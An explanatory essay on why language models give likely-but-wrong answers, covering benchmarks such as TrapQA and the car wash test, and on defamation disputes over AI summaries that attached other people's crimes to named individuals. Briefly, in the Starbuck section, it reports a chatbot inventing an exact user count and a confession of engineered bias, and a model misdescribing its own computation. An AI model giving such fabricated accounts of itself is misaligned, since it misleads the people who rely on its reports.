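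o1 had mostly closed the gap between rare and common tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for first letters, although using second letters took far more tokens. It also sorted words in reverse alphabetical order about as well as in alphabetical order. The gap reappeared when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". McCoy and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason reduces its sensitivity to probability but might not remove it.

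*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a larger test the following year, supports the same conclusion. It gave 18 models three examples of coded text and asked them to work out the rule and decode a fourth. Across nine ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got an average of 45 per cent exactly right, o1 got 41 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 got 26 per cent. The models often wrote a synonym of the right word. An error in decoding a letter would hardly ever produce a synonym, so the models must have been guessing some words from the context. When the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, Claude's score fell from 59 to 25 per cent and that of o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, fell from 24 to 6 per cent.

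All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones presumably decode much better. An assistant that can run code can also avoid the problem by writing a short program, which shifts the letters regardless of what they spell. McCoy and colleagues suggested this in their paper on o1.

### The car wash

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

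Many texts recommend walking short distances, but few explain that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, because readers already know it. "Walk" is therefore a likely continuation, and so are arguments for it. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* polled 35 models. GPT-5.4 Mini's argument for walking was that getting into the car, starting it and parking would usually take longer. This is true, but it is good advice only for someone who doesn't need to bring the car.

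Opper, a company that sells access to many models, had already tested 53 of them in February 2026. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes the test, which forced a choice between walking and driving. According to felix089's summary, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, only 11 got it right the first time, and five were right in all ten repeats. GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all failed. In the later poll, 12 of the 35 models chose driving. That higher share may not mean models had improved, because the two tests covered different models, and by then the question was famous enough for the answer to have entered some models' training data.

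IBM reports in an article about the challenge that defenders of the models called the question a "stupid and unclear example". The question never mentions taking the car, but people fill this in without effort, and advice isn't much use if it works only when the user spells out the obvious.

A more serious problem is that "drive" can be right for the wrong reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model may simply default to driving as the safe answer. They therefore compared questions in which the car has to come along with similar questions in which it doesn't.

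For seven open models, they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance they calculated a score, log P(walk) − log P(drive), which is positive when the model prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. Instead, the scores followed the same curve as for the coffee shop, lowered by a roughly constant amount:

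score for car wash ≈ score for coffee shop + δ

where δ is negative. In other words, the need for the car counted against walking, but a short enough distance could outweigh it. Six of the models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving to the car wash at every distance. But it only weakly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9, or a probability of about 71 per cent (counting only the two options). Its δ of about −2.5 lowers the score for the car wash to roughly −1.6 and the probability of walking to about 17 per cent. It passed the test because its starting score was closer to driving, and otherwise behaved like the other six.

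Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a word or two. For example, one question might involve moving a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and the other a lamp. One option meets the hidden requirement and the other is the tempting shortcut. The table shows how often the July 2026 versions of some of the ten models chose the option that meets the requirement.

| Model | When the requirement applies | When it doesn't | Difference |
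|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

A perfect model would have a difference of 1, and a model that always took the cautious option would have 0. The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers used the same people's ratings to choose the questions.

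Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so it passes questions like the car wash, but it also often answered as if there were a requirement when there was none. GPT-5.4 made both kinds of mistake. It chose the right option only 47 per cent of the time on questions where an object has to be at the destination, as in the car wash. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models chose driving in only 46 per cent of attempts on average. By mid-2026, some leading models had stopped missing this kind of requirement, but others that did well on most hidden requirements still missed it.

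*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test of 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each includes numbers that could prompt a model to do a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined the task 55 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 46 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 14 per cent. The researchers kept tasks that a strong model had already failed, so these figures are a poor guide to how often such errors happen in daily use.

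The Chinese model GLM-5.1 recognised that a task was impossible but carried it out anyway in 44 per cent of cases, and declined in 27 per cent. Models that had gone along with an impossible task could often state why it wouldn't work when Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying fact without the task.

### Prompts that bring up the missing fact

If a model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, a better prompt might help. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a question about a car wash 100 metres away, making 20 attempts with each prompt. Given only the question, the model never answered correctly. When the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85 per cent of the time. When the prompt instead gave details about the user's car, including where it was parked, it was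 right 30 per cent of the time. With all the additions together, it was right every time.

Jo thinks the framework worked because it made the model state the goal before choosing. Once "get the car washed" is in the text, "drive" becomes a more likely continuation. The explanation is plausible, but the effect depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the model given only the framework answered correctly 100 times out of 100, and each time mentioned that the car had to be there. When the same framework was placed inside the long instructions of a working product, the model answered correctly between 0 and 30 per cent of the time.

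Li and colleagues found almost no benefit from prompts on their pairs. Telling four models to think step by step changed the difference score by at most 0.013 in either direction. An instruction to break the goal into steps helped one model, DeepSeek-R1, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made it infer more requirements where there were none. Jo's test would miss this harm because it contains only questions like the car wash. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because most of the models Li and colleagues tried with these prompts already did well when a requirement applied and had little to gain, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had started from zero.

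### Fermi or Einstein?

The car wash example involves a fact that people seldom write down, but models also misapply facts they can state correctly when asked. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* using TrapQA, a set of questions in two parts, with web search and other tools switched off.

The larger part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both, then a fact that rules one out, and the model has to name the other. In one version, the model gets only the two names with the question. In another, it also gets both scientists' profiles. The researchers asked separately about the two facts behind each question, one showing that the wrong scientist doesn't fit and one showing that the right one does.

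| Model | Reasoning | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles | Both facts right when asked separately | Errors when both facts were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 76.34% | 18.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22% | 0% | 86.26% | 2.62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | None | 37.23% | 3.38% | 59.52% | 34.46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | Yes | 10.56% | 0% | 79.28% | 6.04% |
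| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 2.50% | 0% | 97.13% | 2.01% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 3.15% | 0% | 97.74% | 2.59% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76% | 0% | 85.54% | 7.91% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26% | 0% | 87.04% | 6.25% |

The last column gives the errors as a share of the questions for which the model knew both facts. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got nearly one in five of these questions wrong, and these errors made up 61 per cent of its total. The model may have guessed some answers to the separate questions correctly, and some wrong choices may have been chance draws from a distribution that favoured the right name. Even so, ignorance can't explain all the errors. In each of the eight configurations, the model had both facts wrong in at most 5.5 per cent of its errors.

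Gemini's low error rates call for some caution because Hu and colleagues used a Gemini model to write the questions. The finding that models make errors despite knowing the facts doesn't depend on that, since it holds for all four model families.

The other part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions with two options. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the model has to say whether to bring the tractor or walk there without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16.2 per cent of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 3.6 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2 Chat 36.4 per cent. On 211 of the 500 questions, at least one model was wrong. These prompts contain the decisive detail, so the models weren't failing to recall a fact.

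### A theorem about shortcuts

Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error with a simplified account of how a model reaches an answer. A prompt contains keys, which are features that hint at what the question is about. A key calls up a task, such as naming the person associated with a theory, and the task leads to an answer. The model is unsure which key and task apply, so its probability for an answer is a weighted average over the possibilities:

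P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

Here z is the prompt, y the answer, k a key and t a task, and the sum runs over all pairs of keys and tasks. Before the prompt adds any evidence, each pair has weight π(k, t), which is the key's frequency in the pretraining text times the task's frequency when that key appears.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. The description is of a physicist and university teacher who made major contributions but did not formulate the theory of special relativity. The answer is Fermi, because Einstein formulated the theory. But a great deal of text connects special relativity with Einstein, and very little is about who didn't formulate it, so the common association can lead a model to answer "Einstein" despite the word "not".

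Their Theorem 3.4 compares the two. Writing π(shortcut) and π(correct) for the frequencies of the two paths, it states that, approximately,

P(Einstein | z) / P(Fermi | z) ≥ [π(shortcut) / π(correct)] × [P(Einstein | shortcut) / P(Fermi | correct)] ≥ 1

Suppose the shortcut is 99 times as common in the pretraining text as the correct path, and each path leads to its own answer 95 per cent of the time. The model then answers "Einstein" about 94 times in 100 (0.99 × 0.95) and "Fermi" about once (0.01 × 0.95), a ratio of about 99 to 1.

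The word "not" has no effect on this result because, under Assumption 3.1, once a prompt has put forward two candidates, nothing else in the prompt changes their relative weight. Assumption 3.2 is the equivalent for tasks. The result then depends only on the frequencies, and Hu and colleagues define the shortcut as the path with the higher frequency. They also assume that the shortcut gives its answer at least as high a probability as the correct path gives its own. The theorem follows, but its assumptions come close to including its conclusion.

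If the word "not" makes the correct path B times as plausible relative to the shortcut, the odds in favour of Einstein are 99/B. Assumption 3.1 sets B to 1, which leaves this evidence out. If B is 10, the odds still favour Einstein by almost 10 to 1, but if B is 1,000, they favour Fermi by about 10 to 1. So the model goes wrong only if the shortcut's advantage in frequency outweighs the evidence in the prompt. Hu and colleagues derive a more general bound like this, which is much more believable than the theorem. But predicting a particular error with it requires both the frequencies and B, and they could not measure either for these commercial models.

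Their own experiments fit the strict assumption badly. If the keys are the two names, the assumption implies that a model would choose Einstein whether the decisive fact ruled out Einstein or Fermi. It would be wrong every time the description ruled out the more frequent name. The ruled-out scientist was the more famous one in around 61 per cent of the questions, so if fame is a fair guide to frequency, the error rate should have been about the same. The actual rates were 2.5 to 37 per cent. Models also made fewer errors when the ruled-out scientist was the more famous one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning got 17 per cent of those questions wrong, compared with 34 per cent of the others.

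Adding the profiles to the prompt also reduced errors to almost nothing, so the text around the names clearly can change their relative weight.

Hu and colleagues respond to the result on fame by suggesting that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular prize, post or field, rather than a preference for famous names. This may be right and would fit the Einstein example, but nobody has counted how often such links appear in the models' training text. They also say that Assumption 3.1 is meant for candidates that seldom appear together in pretraining. Einstein and Fermi surely appear together in a lot of writing about physics, so even the paper's own example may fall outside the assumption. TrapQA is good evidence that models misapply facts they know, but much weaker evidence that they do so because the shortcut is frequent.

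### How much more reasoning helps

Higher reasoning settings cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors on the scientists by about three quarters, and DeepSeek's reasoning model made fewer than a third as many errors as its chat model. GPT-5.2 improved only slightly. Gemini's errors rose from 73 to 92 out of 2,925, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In all three examples, the model tends towards the likely answer even though the question has a definite answer that doesn't depend on likelihood. Reasoning seems to help most when it puts the deciding fact into the text before the answer. Prabhakar and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4 to go through the same decoding steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter. Its accuracy was then about the same as with no steps. The letters helped because GPT-4 could use them as context for what came next. Jo's result with the stated goal and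 the effect of adding the scientists' profiles also fit this explanation. But the model can still give the likely answer when the deciding fact is in the text, as when GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly and then wrote a different word.

Errors of this kind are hard to detect from the model alone. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and measured how often each one rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Methods based on the model's uncertainty scored 53 to 58 per cent, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. Methods that read its internal state, where other researchers had found signals for unfamiliar names, scored 57 to 66 per cent. A program that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles scored 99 per cent.

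## People given other people's crimes

Models given both scientists' profiles almost never confused the two, but each profile covered only one person, under that person's name. Ordinary web pages mix information about different people. A language model writes Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above many search results, using pages the search engine has just fetched. Some of these summaries have allegedly misidentified people as murderers or sex offenders.

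A model can falsely attribute a crime to someone in two ways. It can attach true facts about one person, place or organisation to another, which is called entity conflation, or it can invent the facts outright. Conflation can happen even when every source is accurate, as the title of Forrester (2026), *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, suggests. It is harder to catch than invention because someone who checks will find that the crime, the sentence and the prison are all real.

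### A life sentence that belongs to Larry Hall

James Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiring to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. He agreed to gather evidence for the FBI against a fellow prisoner, the suspected serial killer Larry Hall, in exchange for a pardon. Keene later wrote a memoir about it, which Apple TV turned into the series *Black Bird*.

Keene is now suing Google for defamation. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the court's ruling of 14 September 2026, which sets out the allegations. Between 24 May and 27 June 2025, Google allegedly displayed at least four false Overviews about Keene. Three appeared in searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth". According to these, he was serving life without parole for multiple convictions, was serving life without parole for the murders of three women, and had been convicted of drug trafficking.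 The fourth appeared in a search for "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" and described him as "serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina". Each Overview linked to a Wikipedia page that made no such claims about him.

The fourth alleged Overview matches, almost word for word, a sentence about Hall in a copy of Wikipedia's article *Jimmy Keene*. The article describes how Keene won Hall's trust in prison, then says that Hall remains in prison and has confessed to over twenty murders. The next sentence reads "He is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina." Confusion with Hall is therefore by far the most likely explanation.

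Why the system misread "He" is a matter of inference. Suppose that in articles about a man, 95 of every 100 sentences beginning with "He" are about the man in the title. A model that always reads them this way is right 95 times and attributes facts about someone else to him the other five. The question may have made the error more likely. Whether Keene is still alive is a question about the present, and the sentence about Butner is in the present tense, while most of Keene's story is in the past. If the system picked out that sentence without the one before it, Hall's name was missing from the text, and even a perfect predictor would probably have chosen Keene.

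The "murders of three women" don't come from this passage, which mentions more than twenty confessions. That Overview may have drawn on another page about Hall, or the model may have made up the number.

Keene says he complained to Google on 27 May, on 31 May and again after 27 June 2025, and that Google apologised each time and blamed its AI. He filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises. It adds these alleged statements:

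| Date in 2026 | Alleged wording about Keene |
|---|---|
| 15 June | "He is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina" |
| 8 July | "successful drug/gun dealer" |
| 27 September | "former drug-dealing kingpin" |
| 28 September | A ten-year sentence in 1996 for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy" |

The June statement is the most informative. JetStream's *AI Advisory* describes tests of Overviews, which ran on Gemini 2 in October 2025 and on Gemini 3 in February 2026. If Keene's dates are right, the same false sentence appeared before and after a change of model. This suggests that something about the article leads different models to misread it in the same way, and makes an unlucky sample from the next-token distribution a poor explanation.

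The later statements seem to distort Keene's own record rather than attributing Hall's to him. Keene received a ten-year sentence in a drug case, but he says he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was never a kingpin. Google had not answered the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it, and no court has decided whether any of the allegations are true.

### A cancelled concert in Nova Scotia

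Ashley MacIsaac is a fiddler from Cape Breton in Nova Scotia, Canada, who has won three Juno awards. He was due to play for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, on 19 December 2025. The First Nation cancelled the concert after community members complained about what they had seen in Google's AI Overviews, according to Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026). CKOM reports that MacIsaac learned of the summary when the First Nation confronted him with it.

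MacIsaac alleges that the summary listed convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, as well as 20 years on a sex offender registry. None of this was true. *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy* (Stoddard, 2026) quotes the apology from the First Nation, which acknowledged that an AI-assisted search had "mistakenly associated you with offences unrelated to you".

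Gadget Review reports that the Overview had confused MacIsaac with a convicted man who shares his surname. Gizmodo's early report, *Prominent Canadian Musician Says Gig Was Cancelled*, presented the mistaken identity as MacIsaac's own account. This is plausible because MacIsaac is a common surname in Cape Breton, but a matching surname is weaker evidence of conflation than the matching sentence in Keene's case.

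The evidence of harm is stronger in MacIsaac's case than in Keene's, because the organisers have said they cancelled the concert over incorrect information from an AI search. MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026. He is seeking $1.5 million, split equally between general, aggravated and punitive damages. According to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*, he argues that Google is liable for "foreseeable republication", meaning it should have expected people to pass the claims on.

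### The whistleblower and the father

A model can also describe a real event but confuse a person's role in it. In 2023, Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, said that ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery scandal and claimed he had gone to prison for it. Hood was in fact the whistleblower. yam News' *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of such disputes, reports that his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error. By February 2024 he had decided not to sue, mainly because of the cost.

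Hood and Keene both helped to expose a crime, which makes this error more likely because text about them is full of words like "bribery", "murder" and "prison". A model that relies on which words appear near a name will associate the name with the crime, and a single verb may be all that distinguishes the man who reported the crime from the man who committed it. Witnesses, victims and judges are presumably at risk for the same reason.

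Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case is the reverse of Keene's. Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT about himself and got a story in which he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The crimes never happened, but the story had the correct home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In March 2025, the privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that OpenAI had broken the European rule requiring personal data to be accurate.

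Keene's alleged Overview gave a real sentence to the wrong man, whereas Holmen's story was about the right man but included a crime that never happened. The correct details made the story more dangerous, because a neighbour who recognised the town and the children would have had some reason to believe the rest. OpenAI said the answer came from a version of ChatGPT that has since gained web search.

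### Why retrieval does not prevent conflation

Web search is a reasonable remedy for Holmen's problem. A search for a private person returns either pages about that person or nothing useful, and if it returns nothing useful, the assistant can say so. Search helps less when the assistant confuses two people, because the results can include facts about the other person.

Retrieval gives the model different text to work from, but the model still works the same way. A search that matches pages by name can return a page about someone else with the same name. Even the right page may describe several people, and the model still has to work out which sentence is about whom. It may then combine two accurate statements into a false one. For example, a page about Keene may correctly state that another person is serving life in Butner, and the model may attribute that life sentence to Keene.

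The same thing happened to companies in a German case. *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results* reports that when people searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond together with "scam", a word that Google's autocomplete suggested, the Overview began "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices". The Overview then listed subscription traps, poor customer service and content that stayed locked even for people who had paid. The Munich Regional Court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies that really were suspect. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) reports that the court also found that the summary drew connections which none of the linked sources made. The wording of the search probably contributed, because pages about honest companies seldom mention scams, so adding the word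 favours pages about other firms.

To catch this error, a check has to establish whom each sentence on the cited page is about before comparing it with the answer. That is the same step that went wrong in the first place. Checking only that the answer's words appear on the page would miss the error, because the sentence about Butner does appear in Wikipedia.

Links are also weaker evidence than they look. JetStream reports on a study that the start-up Oumi carried out for the *New York Times*, using the SimpleQA questions as Google searches. Overviews were right 85 per cent of the time in October 2025 and 91 per cent in February 2026. But the share of right answers that the linked sources did not properly support rose from 37 to 56 per cent. Multiplying these figures out gives the following shares of all answers:

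| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Right and supported by the links | about 54% | about 40% |
| Right but not supported | about 31% | about 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Accuracy improved, but the links became a worse guide to where the answers came from. An unsupported answer can still be right, since the model may know the fact from training, but a reader can't confirm it by following the link. The study doesn't measure how often Overviews mistake one person for another, because the SimpleQA questions are not searches for private individuals.

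### What the companies argue and how courts have ruled

By 15 November 2026, no court had ordered an AI company to pay damages in any of the five disputes that yam News reviewed, which did not include Keene's or MacIsaac's. Most rulings so far are about whether a case may continue.

| Case | Court | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Superior Court in Georgia, US | Judgment for OpenAI, 19 May 2025 |
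| Starbuck v. Meta | Superior Court of Delaware, US | Settled, August 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Federal court in Minnesota, US | Returned to a state court, 9 January 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google | Munich Regional Court, Germany | Temporary injunction, first half of 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Superior Court of Delaware, US | Allowed to proceed, 24 July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Federal court in Illinois, US | Partly allowed to proceed, 14 September 2026; amended complaint, 14 October |
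| MacIsaac v. Google | Ontario Superior Court, Canada | Claim filed, February 2026 |

Wolf River Electric, a solar company, alleges that a Google AI Overview falsely reported that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive practices, and that the cited sources did not support this. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that customers cancelled contracts and that the company is seeking more than $100 million. In January, the court ruled only on procedure, finding that Google had applied too late to move the case to federal court.

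#### Whose words are they?

Search engines have some protection from defamation claims because they direct users to pages other people wrote. In Munich, Google argued that the Overview's content was not its own, according to ASIS International. The court disagreed and treated Google as directly responsible. It reasoned that the AI rewrites results "in its own words and according to its own structure", as quoted in Slashdot's *German Court Holds Google Liable For False AI Overview Answers*.

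This reasoning suits conflation particularly well, because if a false claim arises only when the model joins its sources, nobody else can have published it. Google also argued that users could check the links. According to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*, the judges replied that Overviews would lose much of their usefulness if people had to verify every statement. They added that people can search the web without summaries. Google said that it invests heavily in the quality of Overviews and that the ruling was not yet final.

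According to Forrester, two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. The Hamburg Regional Court took a similar view in September 2025, when it issued an injunction against Elon Musk's company xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about the funding of the campaign group Campact. Both decisions were fast, provisional and about particular statements, so they don't settle German law.

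The equivalent protection in the United States is Section 230, which shields online services from liability for content others provide. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it doesn't cover text an AI generates. In the Delaware case, Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and argued other points in its defence.

#### Would a reader believe it?

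OpenAI won the Walters case partly on this question. The journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary it produced included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains.

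But Riehl had good reason not to believe the summary. He had received fictional answers from ChatGPT before, had seen several warnings that its output could be inaccurate, and had received a reply that it could not provide what he wanted. The Georgia court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the claim as fact.

Google relied on this ruling in the Keene case. It argued in its brief of 12 January 2026 that the disclaimers with Overviews would stop ordinary users from taking them as fact (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). Judge Thomas Durkin was not persuaded. He did not consider the disclaimer at this stage because it is disputed whether Keene's Overviews carried one. He also thought that someone who types a name into a search engine is looking for facts, unlike someone who asks a chatbot to draft a summary, and that a link to Wikipedia makes the reader more likely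 to trust the statement above it.

Durkin's argument seems stronger. A notice that AI "may include mistakes" appears with right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help anyone spot the wrong ones. If about nine in ten Overviews are right, people will learn to believe them. The link doesn't help much either. Oumi's results suggest that the linked page often fails to support even a correct answer, so a reader who finds no support there can't conclude that the answer is false.

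#### Did anyone see it, and who knew?

The activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 false statements by Google's AI tools between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of rape, a 2001 assault conviction, a shooting, and abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. Starbuck also alleges that the tools invented their sources. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesman as saying that the claims mostly concerned hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023 in Bard, its earlier chatbot, but the 22 statements are from 2025.

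Google argued that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements. Starbuck replied that Google's AI had generated text admitting that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to disregard either admission, because Delaware law required her at that stage to accept Starbuck's factual allegations and decide only whether he could possibly win.

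Both admissions are close to worthless as evidence. A language model doesn't normally have access to a count of other people's conversations, and it can easily generate an exact seven-digit figure. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it had added two numbers did not match how it had computed the sum, so there is little reason to trust a chatbot's account of its own design. Google objected that Starbuck was calling its AI a habitual liar while asking the court to believe this one answer. The objection is a good one and should count for more once the parties have to produce evidence. Starbuck also says that two people approached him in 2025 about what Google's AI had told them. If he can identify them, their testimony would be much stronger evidence than the chatbot's answers.

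People who sue have a harder time proving knowledge. In the United States, a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Eugene Volokh points out in Reason (2025) that the knowledge has to be the company's, not the AI's. Adams adds that it has to belong to the people in the company responsible for the publication. But nobody at Google read these statements before they appeared. Walters argued that OpenAI knew its product could hallucinate, but the Georgia court held that this general knowledge was not enough.

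Complaints can affect the outcome of these cases. Starbuck says he wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements, and Keene complained three times in 2025. Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, which also ruled out punitive damages under Georgia law. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that he also admitted the false summary had done him no harm. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on cases like that of MacIsaac, who lost a concert.

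A company that receives a complaint can't delete the false sentence as a newspaper could, because a language model writes a new answer each time. The wording in Keene's list, for example, changed from one month to the next. A cruder remedy is to stop the model from answering. After Hood's complaint, OpenAI changed how the newer version of ChatGPT described him, and the older version showed an error message when someone asked about him.

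## An invented football match and photographs put in the wrong place

James Keene complained when a search summary attributed someone else's crime to him, but there may be nobody to complain about an invented event. In 2025, a football match that never took place stayed in an English police force's files for nearly seven weeks, and then appeared in an official report about whether to let Israeli supporters into a stadium.

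Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in the Europa League at Villa Park in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police at first planned for away supporters but later favoured a ban. On 16 October the city's Safety Advisory Group, a committee that advises the council on safety at sports grounds, decided that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets. The prime minister called this the wrong decision, and the group met again on 24 October to reconsider. The police report for that meeting stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, by the chief inspector of constabulary (Cooke, 2026), lists this first among eight inaccuracies in the police report.

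### How the match entered the report

Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, set out the sequence of events in a letter to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee. On 5 September, the operation's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, a language-model assistant, to look up when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The manager emailed the results the same day to the silver commander, who was responsible for detailed planning. The silver commander noted the match in the operational plan, and the manager mentioned it again on 17 September at the first meeting of the gold group, which set the strategy. The match then appeared as fact in the report, dated 23 October.

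According to a UK Parliament transcript, Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, correctly told MPs that Maccabi's last match in the country had been against Chelsea, and the one before that against Stoke City. The Chelsea match was in 2015.

Guildford's letter doesn't include Copilot's exact answer, so any explanation of how it arrived at West Ham is an inference. The details of the invented match are all close to something true. West Ham played at home on 9 November 2023, against the Greek club Olympiacos. The London club had won the Conference League that June, and Maccabi were playing in its group stage that autumn. Each detail is likely in a text about these clubs and that season, but the combination is false. The bigram models trained on film data could make the same kind of error. The question probably made the error more likely, since asking for the last match implies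 that there is one worth naming, and a match from ten years earlier is an unusual answer.

Guildford told MPs that an officer had searched for the match in the system football officers use for intelligence reports on earlier games, and had found nothing relevant. This was a clue that something was wrong, because a Maccabi match played in London only two years before would normally have had a report. A call to the Metropolitan Police, who would have policed the match, could have settled the question in minutes.

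The invented match also took the place of useful evidence. Mann said that about 3,000 Maccabi supporters had attended the Chelsea match, so the Metropolitan Police should have a report on how they behaved in England. He counted 103 Maccabi away matches in European competitions, and police forces must have assessed nearly all of them. Cooke found that West Midlands Police had spoken only to the Dutch police, about a match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

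### What the chief constable told MPs

MPs first asked about the match on 1 December 2025. The JC reports that Guildford admitted the reference was "completely wrong" and attributed it to "social media scraping". The MP Paul Kohler asked whether the force had put the result of an AI search into the document, and Guildford denied it.

On 6 January 2026 Guildford gave the committee a different explanation. According to JOE, he said "We do not use AI" and that officers had "basically Googled" Maccabi's last visit. The committee's chair, Karen Bradley, asked whether they had used Google's AI function. The question was relevant because someone who searches Google can read an AI Overview without having decided to use AI. Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search.

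By then, Guildford had told the inspectors too that the force had used no AI for the report, but another interviewee had told them clearly that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote that he learned of the Copilot search on 9 January. He corrected his evidence in a letter to the committee three days later. The force's dedicated football officer had also done a Google search, so Guildford's second account was incomplete rather than made up.

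The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that he did not intentionally mislead MPs, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The committee found "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The intelligence manager had no permission to use Copilot for this work. According to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, Bradley told the Commons that the force was still considering whether to allow AI.

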